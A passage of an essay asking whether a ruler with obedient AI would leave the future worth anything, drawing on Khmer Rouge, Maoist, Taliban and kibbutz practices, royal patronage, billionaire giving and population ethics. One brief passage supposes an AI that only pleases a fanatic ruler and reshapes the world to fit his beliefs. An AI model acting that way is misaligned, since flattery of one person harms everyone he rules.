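The critic also objects that the wish for company is too easily satisfied. A racist ruler could spend eternity with a few racist friends, and groups like that don't usually become tolerant by talking among themselves. Tsvi BT thinks the group would eventually get bored. With no other races around, they would stop caring about race and become absorbed in mathematics or literature, and one day they might notice that the people they had shut away were interesting too. The critic answers that the group could erase their memories, or create more entertaining companions who shared their prejudices. People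 can be content for decades with a small circle of like-minded friends, but we don't know whether they could be content for a million years.

Even if Tsvi BT is right about how people tend to change, more time doesn't guarantee that a ruler will change that way. Suppose that each year there is a 2 per cent chance that the ruler's concern for others permanently widens, and a 1 per cent chance that he does something that makes this impossible, such as removing his own empathy. One or the other will happen eventually, and his concern will widen first about two times in three. A million years is hardly better than a thousand, because the outcome depends on the ratio between the two chances. If the ruler is reckless at first, so that the chance of an irreversible mistake is 10 per cent a year for the first ten years, the chance that his concern ever widens falls to about 31 per cent. How rulers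 would behave in the first ten years may therefore matter more than what they would be like after a thousand.

### What could count as evidence

Much historical evidence supports Herd's claim that fear, greed and bad information have caused a great deal of cruelty. His claim that goodwill usually outweighs ill will is plausible for ordinary people but less certain for those who seize power. Nobody has evidence that centuries of security improve a person's character, because nobody has lived that long.

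Hereditary monarchs resembled secure rulers in one respect, since they did not have to fight their way to the top. One LessWrong comment that shares Herd's optimism suggests that they are the closest historical comparison. Many ruled fairly well, but many others ruled very badly, apparently because their courtiers cared only about their own status and got the monarch to care about it too. That supports Herd's view that circumstances shape rulers, but it also suggests that the friends a ruler chooses could matter more than his safety.

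A better test would follow the same leaders as they became more secure and look at how they treated people they didn't fear, need or want anything from. If Herd is right, those people's lives should improve as the leader relaxes. Historians could study this in records of long reigns, but they would have to separate the effects of security from those of age, since older people tend to be less violent.

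Researchers could test Herd's hopes about honest advice much sooner. They could give people an AI adviser that criticises them candidly, let them privately switch to one that flatters them, and count how many still had the candid one after a year. People who kept it might not do so if they ruled the world, but if most people switched within a few weeks, it would be hard to believe that a ruler would tolerate criticism for centuries.

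## Regimes that suppressed family, art and pleasure

A ruler who feels safe and wishes people well might still ban their music or break up their families if he believes music or family life corrupts them. Several twentieth-century rulers did this, although they presumably had the same evolved motives as everyone else. Critics of the floor therefore argue that a ruler's ideology could override the shared core.

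*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* gives the fullest version of this reply. It describes fanatics as people who are completely certain of their beliefs, divide humanity into good and evil, and will use any means to win. They can have what the essay calls "fussy" preferences, meaning they would condemn almost any world we could build, including one full of happy people. Some religious fundamentalists, for example, object to singing, most books and the Smurfs. A ruler with such preferences might love music himself but treat his enjoyment as a temptation.

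### Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge

The Khmer Rouge, a communist movement led by Pol Pot, ruled Cambodia from April 1975 to January 1979. They emptied the towns and put nearly everyone to work on farms, dams and canals. They probably came closer to abolishing private life than any other modern government.

A UN-backed tribunal, the Extraordinary Chambers in the Courts of Cambodia, later tried two of the surviving leaders. According to its *Summary of Judgement in Case 002/02* (2018), the party took over parents' traditional role in choosing spouses. Most people agreed to marry out of fear, and militiamen then watched to make sure the couples had sex, because the leaders wanted a larger population. In the district where the tribunal examined the treatment of Buddhists, officials banned the religion and forced hundreds of monks to give up their robes.

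The UN Commission on Human Rights reported that private households in Cambodia had practically disappeared by 1977. Everyone had to eat in communal kitchens, and children often worked away from their parents. A school textbook from the Documentation Center of Cambodia tells of two villagers who died because they ate a honeycomb without sharing it. It also lists offences that people commonly confessed to, including having sex and grieving for dead relatives.

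The journalist Philip Short describes the thinking behind these rules in his biography of Pol Pot, which includes the chapter *Fires of Purgation*. Party officials told people to free themselves from emotional ties to their husbands, wives and children. Pol Pot warned mothers not to get too entangled with their children. His deputy, Nuon Chea, kept words such as "beauty" and "comfort" off the radio. The party banned sport and children's toys, and in some areas people could not laugh or sing.

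The leaders kept some of this for themselves. Ieng Sary and his wife, Ieng Thirith, both belonged to the senior leadership. Officials ate meat or fish while people from the towns starved. Some rules did apply to the leaders too. Khieu Samphan, later the head of state, married because Pol Pot told him to. But Pol Pot remarried and had a daughter after he lost power. He evidently still wanted a family, but that had not stopped him from breaking up other people's families.

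Some music survived because the party found it useful. According to Short, loudspeakers played songs about pig breeding and irrigation, set to lilting traditional tunes, and one listener recalled that "you started to believe in it". People also broke the rules in secret. The historian Scott Pribble has studied hidden markets in the labour camps, where people swapped luxuries for food and medicine. Conditions depended a lot on the local chief, and people in one north-western district remembered the first year as a happy time.

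Cambodian classical dance barely survived the Khmer Rouge. The UCLA International Institute's *The Near Extinction of Cambodian Classical Dance* reports that former palace dancers hid for fear of execution, and that perhaps 80 to 90 per cent of traditional artists died. The 90 per cent figure is the survivors' estimate from when they found one another again in 1979, according to Brandeis University's *Focus on Cambodia*. Cultural Survival quotes a count of 40 survivors among 190 ballet artists, a loss of 79 per cent. About a quarter of all Cambodians died in those years, so artists seem to have died at roughly three times the general rate, though hunger and overwork killed many of them.

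The suppression ended when Vietnam invaded. The surviving dancers soon formed new troupes, though Malay Mail (2026) reports that too few students now enrol at the national arts school and that money is short. Many couples who had been forced to marry separated as soon as they could, but Forced Marriage Research's *Ao An Case* notes that others stayed together, for example because of tradition or a pregnancy.

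The famine counts against Herd's view that such disasters come mainly from bad information. *Justice and Starvation in Cambodia* argues that the leaders learned what their policies were doing and kept enforcing them strictly. Short thinks people starved because the system failed, not because anyone planned it, and quotes Pol Pot telling officials that food was the most important medicine. But even on Short's account, the leaders knew about the hunger and would not give up the policies that caused it.

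### China's model operas

Mao Zedong launched the Cultural Revolution in 1966 to purge China of old culture and his supposed enemies. His wife, Jiang Qing, a former actress, took charge of the arts. Artdaily's *A dance to the music of Mao* reports that she banned every play, film, opera, ballet and piece of music that counted as "feudalistic and bourgeois". The authorities held the choreographer of one approved ballet in a rehearsal room for nearly three years after a falling-out with Jiang.

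During the campaign, officials also attacked family loyalty by encouraging children to denounce parents who held the wrong opinions. In 1970 a sixteen-year-old, Zhang Hongbing, reported his mother for criticising Mao at home, and the authorities executed her. Many years later he said publicly how much he regretted it.

Jiang and Mao were both secretly devoted to opera, according to The Irish Times' *Stirring a cultural evolution*, even while she helped to destroy the traditional kind. She replaced the old stories of kings and concubines with "model operas" about workers, peasants and soldiers. They were propaganda, but many of the performers were excellent, and University of the Arts Helsinki's *The Cultural Revolution* notes that people later sang the songs at karaoke. Audiences also enjoyed things in them that the party had not planned. China Heritage's *Xi Jinping's Empire of Tedium* quotes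 an account of how the heroine of *Azalea Mountain* enchanted people with her haircut and well-cut blouses.

In 1975, Mao told colleagues that the range of permitted works should gradually widen over the next one to three years. He died in 1976, and his successors arrested Jiang within a month. Only then did traditional opera return to the public stage, partly thanks to performers who had learned their craft in the model operas. Jiang had picked out one of them, Chen Shufang, when Chen was twelve.

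### Afghanistan under the Taliban

The Taliban, an Islamist movement, banned music, television and pictures of living things when they first ruled Afghanistan, from 1996 to 2001, but permitted religious chants without instruments. They closed girls' schools and kept women out of most jobs, though some women taught girls secretly at home. After an American-led invasion removed the Taliban, music returned to Kabul's radio almost at once.

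The Taliban took power again in 2021 and have been tightening the rules since. A law of August 2024 bans women's voices and bare faces in public, and it also restricts men. In its first six months, more than half of the detentions concerned men's beards and hairstyles, the Associated Press (2025) reports. Displaying images of people or animals is again an offence, according to KTVZ's *No music, no Western-style haircuts*.

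The UN mission in Afghanistan, UNAMA, found about 3,300 inspectors, and committees to enforce the law in 28 of the 34 provinces. UN News (2026) reports at least 389 arbitrary arrests in three months, mostly over women's dress, men's hair and beards, and music. In June 2026, inspectors in the city of Herat arrested at least 30 women over their hijabs in three days, according to UNAMA's *Update on the human rights situation in Afghanistan* (2026). The United Nations (2026) found that the Taliban had still given no date for girls to return to secondary school.

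The Taliban's leaders seem to differ in how strictly they follow their own rules. Many officials appear in photographs and videos, and some have reportedly sent their daughters to school abroad. But the supreme leader, Hibatullah Akhundzada, rarely lets anyone photograph him, which suggests that he, at least, believes in the rules and keeps them.

Enforcement is uneven. Centre for Information Resilience's *Variation in the Taliban's Implementation of Restrictions on Women and the Media* (2026) describes laws, decrees and spoken instructions passing through many offices, which gives local officials some room to be lenient. More worryingly, KabulNow's *Nearly Half of Afghan Men Now Enforcing Taliban Morality Law at Home* (2025) reports a UN finding that 44 per cent of men enforced the law on their own families, up from 22 per cent a year earlier. Some may be trying to protect their wives and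 daughters from arrest. Family love can evidently help to enforce the rules, and we can't assume that it will weaken them.

### The kibbutz children's houses

Family life was given up voluntarily in Israel's kibbutzim, which are communities that share their property and make decisions democratically. For decades, the children in most kibbutzim slept in a communal house instead of with their parents. *"Children of the Dream" Revisited* (Aviezer, Van IJzendoorn and colleagues, 1994) cites a sample of 183 societies around the world, none of which had babies sleep away from their parents.

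The kibbutz founders had children sleep apart from their parents, hoping to free women from child care and discourage individualism. The arrangement was also meant to keep children safe in the early years, when they lived in the only brick building and the adults slept in tents. Parents still spent the afternoon and evening with their children and put them to bed. Two women then watched over every child under twelve in the kibbutz, making rounds of the houses and listening over intercoms.

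Some members had doubts long before the system ended. *Discontent from Within* finds criticism of it even in children's books that the kibbutz movement published in the 1940s and 1950s. The move towards family sleeping sped up in the 1960s and 1970s, as kibbutzim grew rich enough to build bigger homes and younger members became less committed to the ideology. Women led the campaign. They still had the main responsibility for children despite communal child care, and many found their other work frustrating. In the 1980s kibbutzim went into debt to enlarge family homes, and by 1994 only 3 of 260 still had communal sleeping.

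Baram was the last kibbutz to give up communal children's houses, when its members voted to let children sleep at home, according to the South China Morning Post's *Kibbutz children go home to parents*. The older children had no vote, and a woman who grew up there told The Independent that they had wanted to stay in the communal houses. They had evidently become attached to the life and to each other. Others who grew up this way were much less happy about it. Nachshon Goltz says in The Jewish Independent's *From kibbutz to Perth* that all 18 children in his year group left because they would not raise their own children the same way, and that only two or three came back.

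Aviezer, Sagi and Van IJzendoorn, in *Balancing the family and the collective in raising children*, argue that communal sleeping in kibbutzim was "predestined to end". That is easier to say in hindsight, and the practice lasted about seventy years even though parents could vote or leave. But the case suggests that people want to live with their children even when they sincerely believe they shouldn't, and act on that wish once they can afford to.

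### Would obedient AI have kept the bans in place?

People who think shared human nature guarantees the future some minimum value can fairly say that the core of that nature survived everywhere. Cambodians danced again, the Chinese went back to their old operas, and kibbutz parents took their children home. The rulers kept that core too, judging by Pol Pot's second family and Mao's secret love of opera.

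But in Cambodia, China and Afghanistan in 2001, what the regimes had suppressed came back only after the rulers had gone. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* points out that protesters have never overthrown the most totalitarian regimes. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, foreign armies defeated the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge, and the governments of North Korea and Iran have lasted for decades. Obedient AI would remove most of what ended or softened past bans.

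| What limited suppression | Example | With obedient AI |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign armies | Vietnam's invasion of Cambodia | No rival power is left to invade |
| The ruler's death | Mao in 1976 | Medicine might postpone it indefinitely |
| Lenient or lazy officials | Kinder village chiefs in Cambodia | Machines apply every rule everywhere |
| Need for workers | Pol Pot's orders to feed people and let them rest | Machines do the work |
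| Votes and the freedom to leave | Kibbutz parents | The ruler can refuse both |

The length of a ban matters as much as its severity. If a regime has a 5 per cent chance of falling each year, it lasts 20 years on average, and people who remember the old songs will still be alive when it falls. If obedient AI cuts the chance to 0.1 per cent, the average is 1,000 years. Khmer dance survived because the Khmer Rouge's terror lasted less than four years, and about one dancer in five lived through it and could teach again. After a thousand years, nobody could teach it unless the ruler had kept recordings. People could probably still invent new music, as long as the ruler hadn't used technology to remove their wish for it.

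Poverty is the one limit whose removal might help. Shortages made the Khmer Rouge crueller, and cramped homes helped keep kibbutz children in dormitories. A ruler with obedient AI could give every family a large house. But kibbutz parents brought their children home because they were free to spend their new wealth as they chose, and a ruler might not allow his subjects that freedom.

### Suppression as an end and as a means

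A secure ruler would not need a ban that served only to keep him in power. Many of the bans described here served that purpose at least in part, since an insecure government may fear people's loyalty to their families and temples.

Other bans follow from the ruler's idea of a good life, and he would have no reason to drop these. The two kinds are hard to tell apart because most governments have mixed motives. One of Pol Pot's aides told Short that the towns were emptied to stop enemies from using the townspeople to cause trouble and to protect party officials from being corrupted by city life. Obedient AI would deal with the first problem, but a ruler who thought cities were corrupting might still want to empty them.

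If rulers keep a ban at great expense and it adds little to their security, they probably want it for its own sake. Afghanistan International's *Taliban's Restrictions On Women May Cost Afghanistan $1.4B Yearly, Says UN* (2025) reports World Bank estimates that the Taliban's limits on women's education and work could cost the country $1.4 billion a year. I find it hard to see how keeping girls out of school makes the government safer, so I think at least some of its leaders want these rules for religious reasons. The evidence isn't conclusive, because strict rules may also keep hardline fighters loyal. Jiang Qing's case is even less clear. She enjoyed opera but objected to what the old operas taught, so she might have relaxed once she stopped caring what audiences believed, or she might never have stopped caring.

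In the online discussion of *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, one participant contrasts fanatics with "pure conquerors", who want power but have no great doctrine to impose. A pure conqueror would be open to compromise and to changing his mind, so he could easily let his subjects keep their songs. A fanatic may not want to change his mind. If an AI offered to make him more like the person he wished to be, he might ask to become more devout. The essay imagines a theocratic leader whose AI would have to tell him that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities. An AI that aimed only to please him might instead reshape the world to fit his beliefs.

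So obedient AI would make suppression less likely if the ruler wants it only as a means of control, but much harder to escape if he wants it for its own sake. Althaus adds in an online comment that future disagreements may be more about final values, because great abundance would give people less reason to argue over jobs and prices.

Nobody knows how likely a fanatical ruler is. The essay estimates that 6 to 12 per cent of people are fanatics, but this figure is based mostly on surveys about support for violence and depends heavily on the threshold for counting someone as a fanatic. The essay counts only Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan as clearly fanatical states, which together produce about 0.5 per cent of the world's income. None of them is close to leading in AI. But fanatics are unusually willing to stage coups, and a new ideology can spread quickly. The Nazi party was less than 25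 years old when the Holocaust began.

A ruler who only forbade things would probably still leave the future slightly better than an empty one, because there would be approved songs, some forms of companionship, and whatever pleasures the ruler allowed himself. Punishment could make the future far worse than empty. The essay reports a survey in which 11 to 14 per cent of people in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, and 19 to 25 per cent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, agreed that if hell did not exist, we should create it. The same people also said that the most evil should suffer unbearable pain forever, and that at least 1 per cent of humanity deserves this. Only 1,084 of the 3,082 respondents met the researchers' criteria, and agreeing with a survey statement about an imaginary hell has no consequences. But 1 per cent of humanity is about 80 million people, and a ruler who sincerely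 held these views would want them to suffer even if they were no threat to him.

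## What rulers and the very rich have done with their wealth

Most rulers have bought beautiful things instead of banning them. A defender of the floor can cite their palaces, gardens and paintings as evidence that power leaves human tastes in place, but rulers build palaces for several reasons. A ruler may love the architecture, which would be evidence that power has not spoiled his own enjoyment (*retained taste*). He may want his subjects to enjoy it too, which would be evidence of concern for others. Or he may only want to look powerful, which would be evidence of neither, because a misaligned AI that needed to impress people might build a palace for the same reason.

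To separate these motives, we can look for things a ruler enjoyed when he had nothing else to gain from them, and for things he gave to people who could do nothing for him.

### Art, honour and famine relief

The Medici family made its money in banking and dominated Florence for most of the fifteenth century without holding a crown. In a short memoir, Lorenzo de' Medici calculated that the family had spent 663,755 florins on charity, buildings and taxes between 1434 and 1471, or about 18,000 a year. We can't tell how much of this went on art. Lorenzo was pleased with the spending because he thought it had brought the family honour, which has little to do with beauty. His grandfather Cosimo had also worried about his soul. According to Vespasiano da Bisticci, a bookseller who knew him, Cosimo feared that he had earned some of his money sinfully, and when the pope suggested that he spend 10,000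 florins on a monastery, he spent more than 40,000.

Lorenzo's private habits are better evidence of his taste. He wrote poetry, some of it very good, and collected carved gems, which he showed only to chosen visitors. The inventory made after his death lists one stone bowl at 10,000 florins and many of his paintings at a few dozen florins or less. His love of art and poetry did not make him gentle. After conspirators wounded him and killed his brother in 1478, his supporters and the city's magistrates killed about eighty people, and the magistrates paid Botticelli to paint the hanged men on a public wall.

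Estimates based on the royal accounts suggest that Louis XIV of France spent about 80 million livres on Versailles during his reign. Building usually took a few per cent of the crown's spending, but in 1685 it took more than a tenth. Versailles helped him keep the nobility close and impress foreign ambassadors, but he also seems to have loved the place. He had danced in court ballets as a young man, he played the guitar, and he wrote several versions of a guide to the best route around his gardens. There was never enough water to run all the fountains at once, so the staff whistled to one another to turn them on as he approached.

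He loved war at least as much. In 1689 he melted down his silver furniture to pay for one, recovering a fraction of what the furniture had cost. He had also put thousands of soldiers to work digging a canal to bring more water to the fountains, and many died of disease before he abandoned it. By some accounts, he told his heir from his deathbed not to copy his taste for buildings or for war.

A touching monument of this kind is the Taj Mahal, the tomb that the Mughal emperor Shah Jahan built in Agra for his wife Mumtaz Mahal. She died in 1631 after giving birth to their fourteenth child, and court historians report that he gave up music and fine clothes for about two years. The official chronicle puts the cost of the tomb at 5 million rupees, half of what he spent on a jewelled throne, though later writers give much higher figures for the tomb. The empire's revenue was about 220 million rupees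 a year by the late 1640s, so on the official figure the tomb cost about 2 per cent of one year's revenue, spread over more than a decade.

Mumtaz died in Burhanpur, where the emperor was directing a war during one of the worst famines in Indian history. According to the same chronicle, he opened soup kitchens, gave the poor 5,000 rupees every Monday for twenty weeks, and sent another 50,000 to the city of Ahmedabad. These cash gifts totalled 150,000 rupees, or 1.5 per cent of the price of the throne. He also waived about 7 million rupees in taxes, although starving farmers could hardly have paid them. So Shah Jahan had some concern for strangers, but much less than he had for his wife or his jewels. His concern also didn't extend to his whole family, since he had a brother and several other male relatives killed when he came to power.

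### Ceaușescu's palace

Nicolae Ceaușescu, Romania's communist dictator, began building a gigantic palace in Bucharest in 1984. The government demolished a large part of the old city and moved about 40,000 people to make room for the palace and the avenue leading to it. Meanwhile, Romanians queued for rationed food and lived in unheated flats because Ceaușescu wanted to pay off the country's foreign debt. He visited the site often and reportedly made the builders redo the marble staircases until they suited him. Soldiers shot him in December 1989, before the palace was finished.

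His interest in staircases may have come from real aesthetic pleasure, or only from a wish to have everything his own way. The building was also meant to hold government offices, and its size would have impressed visitors whether or not he liked it. So the palace clearly shows only that he wanted something grand and could make other people pay for it. It is poor evidence of taste, and the demolitions and ration queues make it hard to treat as evidence of concern for Romanians.

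### Leopold II

Belgians called Leopold II, their king from 1865 to 1909, the Builder King. He gave Brussels a triumphal arch and a wide avenue leading out to Tervuren, where he built a palatial museum. He paid for a long covered promenade and other improvements in the seaside resort of Ostend. At his palace in Laeken, he added to an enormous complex of glasshouses that the public can still visit for a few weeks each spring. He also built a Japanese tower and a Chinese pavilion nearby.

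Much of the money for Leopold's later projects came from the Congo Free State, a territory about 76 times the size of Belgium that he owned personally from 1885. His officials claimed the forests and everything that grew in them, then ordered villagers to bring in wild rubber. If a village delivered too little, soldiers might hold its women hostage, burn its houses or shoot people. Officers wanted proof that their men had not wasted ammunition, so soldiers cut off the hands of the dead, and sometimes of the living. The historian Jules Marchal estimated that Leopold made about 220 million francs from the Congo. In 1901 Leopold set aside a region several times the size of Belgium to fund his building projects, and he hid the source of some of the money by falsely claiming it came from private donors.

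Nobody knows how many people died, because nobody had counted the inhabitants beforehand. Estimates of the fall in population run from about one million to more than ten million. Many of the deaths came from disease and hunger, which spread as people fled the soldiers or spent their days collecting rubber instead of growing food. Leopold never visited the Congo, but missionaries and diplomats publicised the killings for years, and a commission he appointed confirmed many of the abuses in 1905.

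Leopold had some ordinary human attachments but lacked others. He wept at the funeral of his nine-year-old son. He loved plants, spent much of his old age among his glasshouses, and died in a pavilion beside them. But he was on terrible terms with his daughters, and he reportedly disliked music. In 1900 he offered many of his estates to the Belgian state on the condition that it never sell them. This preserved parks for the public, but it also kept the land out of his daughters' inheritance.

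Leopold II's love of gardens and architecture did not restrain him. It may have made things worse, because each new project gave him another reason to demand rubber. Obedient AI could have built his glasshouses without forced labour, but it would not have made him want to help the Congolese, and his taste in architecture is no evidence that he wanted to.

Leopold's generosity to Belgians is ambiguous too, because he could not govern Belgium without its parliament and he wanted the country to look like a great power. When Belgium took the Congo from him in 1908, the government agreed to spend 45.5 million francs on finishing his building projects. It also promised him another 50 million, which the Congo would pay, in gratitude for his sacrifices.

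### What survives

The hunger of the people who paid for a ruler's monuments leaves much less evidence than the monuments do. Before handing over the Congo, Leopold had his staff burn the colony's archives in Brussels, which took about eight days, but his triumphal arch still stands there. Visitors to Bucharest can tour Ceaușescu's palace, but the streets he demolished to make room for it are gone. Patrons often paid the chroniclers as well, as Shah Jahan did, so the written record of their kindness comes partly from their own employees.

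We also hear most about the rulers who built the most. Frederick William I of Prussia dismissed most of his court musicians when he became king in 1713 and spent most of his revenue on the army. He built no equivalent of Versailles, so he is left off lists of great patrons, and lists that omit such kings exaggerate how much rulers care about art. But a ruler can have a taste for art without leaving much to see. Frederick William painted pictures to distract himself from his gout, and signed some of them in Latin as painted in torment.

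The same bias can hide concern for others. A king who cut taxes and stayed out of wars might have done far more good than Louis XIV, but he would have left no palace for people to visit. Historians could partly avoid this bias by studying every ruler of a dynasty, instead of only the famous ones, and comparing what each spent on himself with what he did for his poorest subjects in a famine.

### How much billionaires give

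Like rulers, today's billionaires have far more money than they need for themselves, and their gifts are easier to count. *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, puts total billionaire wealth at about $16 trillion. If it earns 5 per cent a year after inflation, billionaires could spend $800 billion a year without getting any poorer. They give away about $50 billion a year, or about 6 per cent of what they could spend.

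Altrata, a company that collects data on wealthy people, counted 3,795 billionaires worth $15.1 trillion in 2025. Using that total would raise the share only slightly, to 6.6 per cent. But the share depends heavily on the assumed income, and recent gains have been much larger than 5 per cent. The 400 richest Americans gained $1.4 trillion in a year, or 21 per cent, according to Mark (2026), in *George Soros named worlds most generous billionaire*. Even if those 400 people had given the whole $50 billion, it would have been less than 4 per cent of their gains.

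Giving six per cent of income is fairly generous by ordinary standards. Individual Americans gave $392 billion in 2024, according to the Institute for Policy Studies report *The Giving Pledge at 15*, which is a little under 2 per cent of their disposable income. But unlike billionaires, most people need nearly all their income to live on.

Newer totals cover different groups of people. Americans worth at least $30 million, most of whom are not billionaires, gave about $107 billion in 2025 (Randall 2026, *US ultra wealthy gave $107bn in 2025 as philanthropy reshapes wealth planning*). The 50 donors on an annual list of the largest American gifts gave $22.4 billion that year (Independent Tribune, *TOP 50 DONORS*). A commentator quoted in Fortune (2026) noticed that no woman appears on that list alone, so it leaves out MacKenzie Scott, who gave $7 billion in 2025 (Lake 2026, *MacKenzie Scott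 alone accounted for one-third of America's $19.2 billion in megagifts*).

Lifetime giving by America's 25 leading philanthropists rose by $34 billion in a year, to $275 billion, according to TBS's *America's most generous givers*. If these 25 people gave anything like $34 billion that year, the figure of $50 billion for all the world's billionaires is probably not much too high, and may be too low. But the 25 had given only 14 per cent of their combined wealth over their lifetimes, the lowest share since 2021, because their fortunes had grown faster than their gifts.

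Lifetime figures for less generous billionaires are much lower. Fortune (2025) reports that billionaires had donated or pledged about $185 billion over a decade, or 3.25 per cent of their wealth. That implies total wealth of about $5.7 trillion, so the figures presumably cover only American billionaires.

### Money that waits in foundations

Very rich people in the United States often give to a *private foundation*, a charity that the donor or the donor's family usually controls. They can also give to a *donor-advised fund*, an account at a charity from which the donor recommends grants. In both cases the donor can claim a tax deduction immediately, but the money may take years to reach people who need it. Estimates of a billionaire's giving can therefore differ enormously, depending on whether they include money still held in the foundation or fund.

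Elon Musk is an extreme example. He has moved $8.5 billion of shares, about 1 per cent of his wealth, to his foundations, but Forbes' *Reranking The World’s Billionaires By Wealth* estimates that they have passed on only about $500 million, or 0.06 per cent of his wealth. His giving therefore looks 17 times as large if it includes everything he has transferred to the foundations.

The share of his wealth that Warren Buffett gave away also depends on when we measure it. When the investor died on 1 December 2026, he had given away more than $68 billion (Verbalaitis, 2026, *Legendary Billionaire Investor Warren Buffett Dies at 96*). His remaining fortune of more than $150 billion will go to four foundations run by his children, who have until the end of 2034 to spend it (Fowler, 2026, *The Myth of the Generous Billionaire*). His lifetime gifts were about 31 per cent of the two sums combined.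 If we also count the money he left to the foundations, he gave away close to 100 per cent.

Buffett and Bill Gates launched the Giving Pledge in 2010, and its signers promise to give away at least half their wealth during their lives or in their wills. Fortune reports that nine of the 256 individuals, couples and families who have signed have kept the promise, but most signers are still alive and can keep it when they die. It is fairer to judge the pledge by the signers who have died. Of the 22 American signers who had died by 2025, eight had given away at least half their wealth and some of the other estates were still unsettled, according to the Institute for Policy Studies, which campaigns for higher taxes on the rich.

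The Institute also found that among the 57 American individuals, couples and families who signed in the first year, only Laura and John Arnold had given away more than half their wealth while alive. It calculated that the 32 who were still billionaires had become 166 per cent richer after inflation. The original signers had given about $206 billion, but 80 per cent of it went to private foundations.

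American law requires these foundations to pay out about 5 per cent of their assets a year. The median for the 144 largest was 5.1 per cent in 2024, according to *Gilded Giving 2026* (Collins, DeVaan and colleagues, 2026), while foundations' investments grew by about 12 per cent. A foundation that earned 7 per cent every year and paid out 5 would double its assets in about 35 years without new donations. Donor-advised funds have no minimum payout. Four of the biggest sponsors of such funds still grant about 15 per cent of their holdings a year, nearly three times the rate at the large foundations, though Collins and colleagues complain that they hold $6.84 for every dollar they grant.

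A billionaire who puts money into a foundation can't legally take it back to buy a yacht, so even an idle foundation is some evidence that he is willing to give. It is weaker evidence that he is willing to give up control. Willingness to give up control would matter more in a ruler, because his subjects would depend on his decisions even if he wanted nothing for himself.

### What giving reveals about motives

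Donations can also benefit the donor. Collins and colleagues estimate that American taxpayers cover up to 73 cents of each dollar that an extremely wealthy person gives, and a large gift can put the donor's name on a hospital. People may also be more generous when others are watching, as they seemed to be in Zhu's meta-analysis. Randall reports that about 59 per cent of wealthy donors have given to education in the past decade, more than to any other cause, but a gift to one's old university may have little to do with helping strangers in need.

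Some very rich people do seem to give because they care about strangers. Chuck Feeney, who inspired the Giving Pledge, gave away his entire $8 billion fortune and lived modestly. George Soros never signed the Pledge but has given away an estimated 76 per cent of his fortune (Lake, 2026, *George Soros never signed the Giving Pledge*). Buffett admitted that he had not given up "a meal, a movie, a vacation trip" to make his donations, but this doesn't count against Herd's argument, which requires only a little goodwill from a ruler.

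If Herd is right, though, we might expect most billionaires to have already given away most of their money, since they could do so without noticing any loss of comfort. Jeff Bezos gave $629 million of Amazon shares in 2026, less than 0.3 per cent of his stake (John 2026, *Jeff Bezos gave away $629 million in Amazon stock in 2026*). Moorhouse and MacAskill treat the modest total as weak evidence that even vastly greater wealth would not make people give a much larger share.

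There are other explanations. Founders who give away shares may lose control of their companies, and many people plan to give through their wills. About half of America's roughly one thousand billionaires are at least 70, according to SSIR's *Slow Philanthropy*, so their estates will provide much better evidence over the next twenty years. Giving away billions well is also difficult, and Musk has called philanthropy "very hard" (Fore 2026, *Even as Elon Musk calls philanthropy ‘very hard’*). An obedient AI could do this work for a ruler, and he would not need to hold shares to stay in control. But he would also have no tax bill to reduce by giving, and little reason to fear what people thought of him.

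Averages are also misleading when one person will make all the decisions. The 400 richest Americans had given away $319 billion by 2025, equal to 4.6 per cent of their wealth, according to Graphic Online, but Buffett alone had given a fifth of that total. About three-quarters of the 400 had given less than 5 per cent, and 40 per cent had given less than 1 per cent. A few large donors like Buffett and Soros raise the total for billionaires as a group, but a world with one ruler would depend on that person's generosity.

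## Whether a self-interested ruler would create many flourishing minds or few

A ruler with obedient AI could eventually control far more than one planet. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* estimates that our civilisation could ever affect about 20 billion galaxies. Nearly everything a ruler wanted for himself might fit on one large estate, so the number of flourishing minds would depend on what he did with the rest. He might fill it with people who enjoyed their lives, cover it with monuments to himself, or leave it empty.

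### How much numbers matter

A ruler might keep a court of 1,000 delighted people in an otherwise empty universe. The courtiers fall in love, tell jokes and play music, so this future contains the whole shared core. How its value compares with that of a larger future depends on how we count value.

On the *total view*, the value of a future is the sum of everyone's wellbeing, so twice as many equally happy people are twice as good. An ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value. *Bounded* views set a limit on how good things can get, and each extra life adds less as a future approaches that limit. On the *average view*, only the average person's wellbeing matters.

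*No Easy Eutopia* describes a "common-sense utopia" of 100 billion free and wonderfully happy people. In a worked example where extinction scores 0 and the best achievable future scores 1, it gives this utopia 0.8 on a bounded view and 0.0001 on an unbounded one. The table extends these illustrative scores to other populations, assuming that everyone is equally happy and that *n* people score *n*/(*n* + 25 billion) on the bounded view.

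| People alive at any time | Total view | Bounded view | Average view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (the court) | 0.000000000001 | 0.00000004 | 1 |
| 8 billion | 0.000008 | 0.24 | 1 |
| 100 billion | 0.0001 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 1 million billion | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |

So on a bounded view, a utopia in one solar system can be nearly as good as a vast one, while the court still has almost no value. We could lower the limit until 1,000 people came close to it, but then eight billion happy people would be hardly better than those 1,000. The average view ranks the court with the largest future, but it also implies that creating a happy person makes things worse if everyone else is slightly happier.

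If a bounded view's limit applies to the whole universe, and the universe contains many alien civilisations, humanity's contribution is so small that each new life adds nearly as much value as the last. The view then behaves like the total view in practice. Other bounded views set separate limits for happiness and suffering. On these views, a ruler who filled every galaxy with happy people but kept one solar system of wretched ones could lose more than half the value of the future, because no amount of extra happiness would make up for the suffering.

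On most of these views, the court is better than nothing as long as nobody there is suffering. The number of people matters more to someone who compares expected values. On the total view, a one-in-a-million chance that a misaligned AI would build the common-sense utopia is worth as much as 100,000 happy people, a hundred times the number at the ruler's court.

### The abundance argument

A very rich ruler runs out of things to buy for himself, which is a good reason to expect him to create more than a court. As Moorhouse and MacAskill explain in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, self-interested wishes usually have steeply diminishing returns. A second palace adds less to the owner's life than the first. But if a ruler cares about other people at all, feeding the millionth family may matter to him as much as feeding the first. Someone with even a weak wish to help should therefore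 spend more and more on other people as he gets richer.

Suppose a ruler gets ln(1 + *x*) units of satisfaction from spending *x* units of resources on himself, where ln is the natural logarithm, and a millionth of a unit from each unit he spends on others. He is very selfish, since he gets nearly 700,000 times as much satisfaction from spending his first unit on himself as from giving it away. But after he has spent *x* units on himself, the next one adds only about 1/(1 + *x*), which falls to a millionth when *x* reaches 999,999. After that, he does better by spending the rest on other people.

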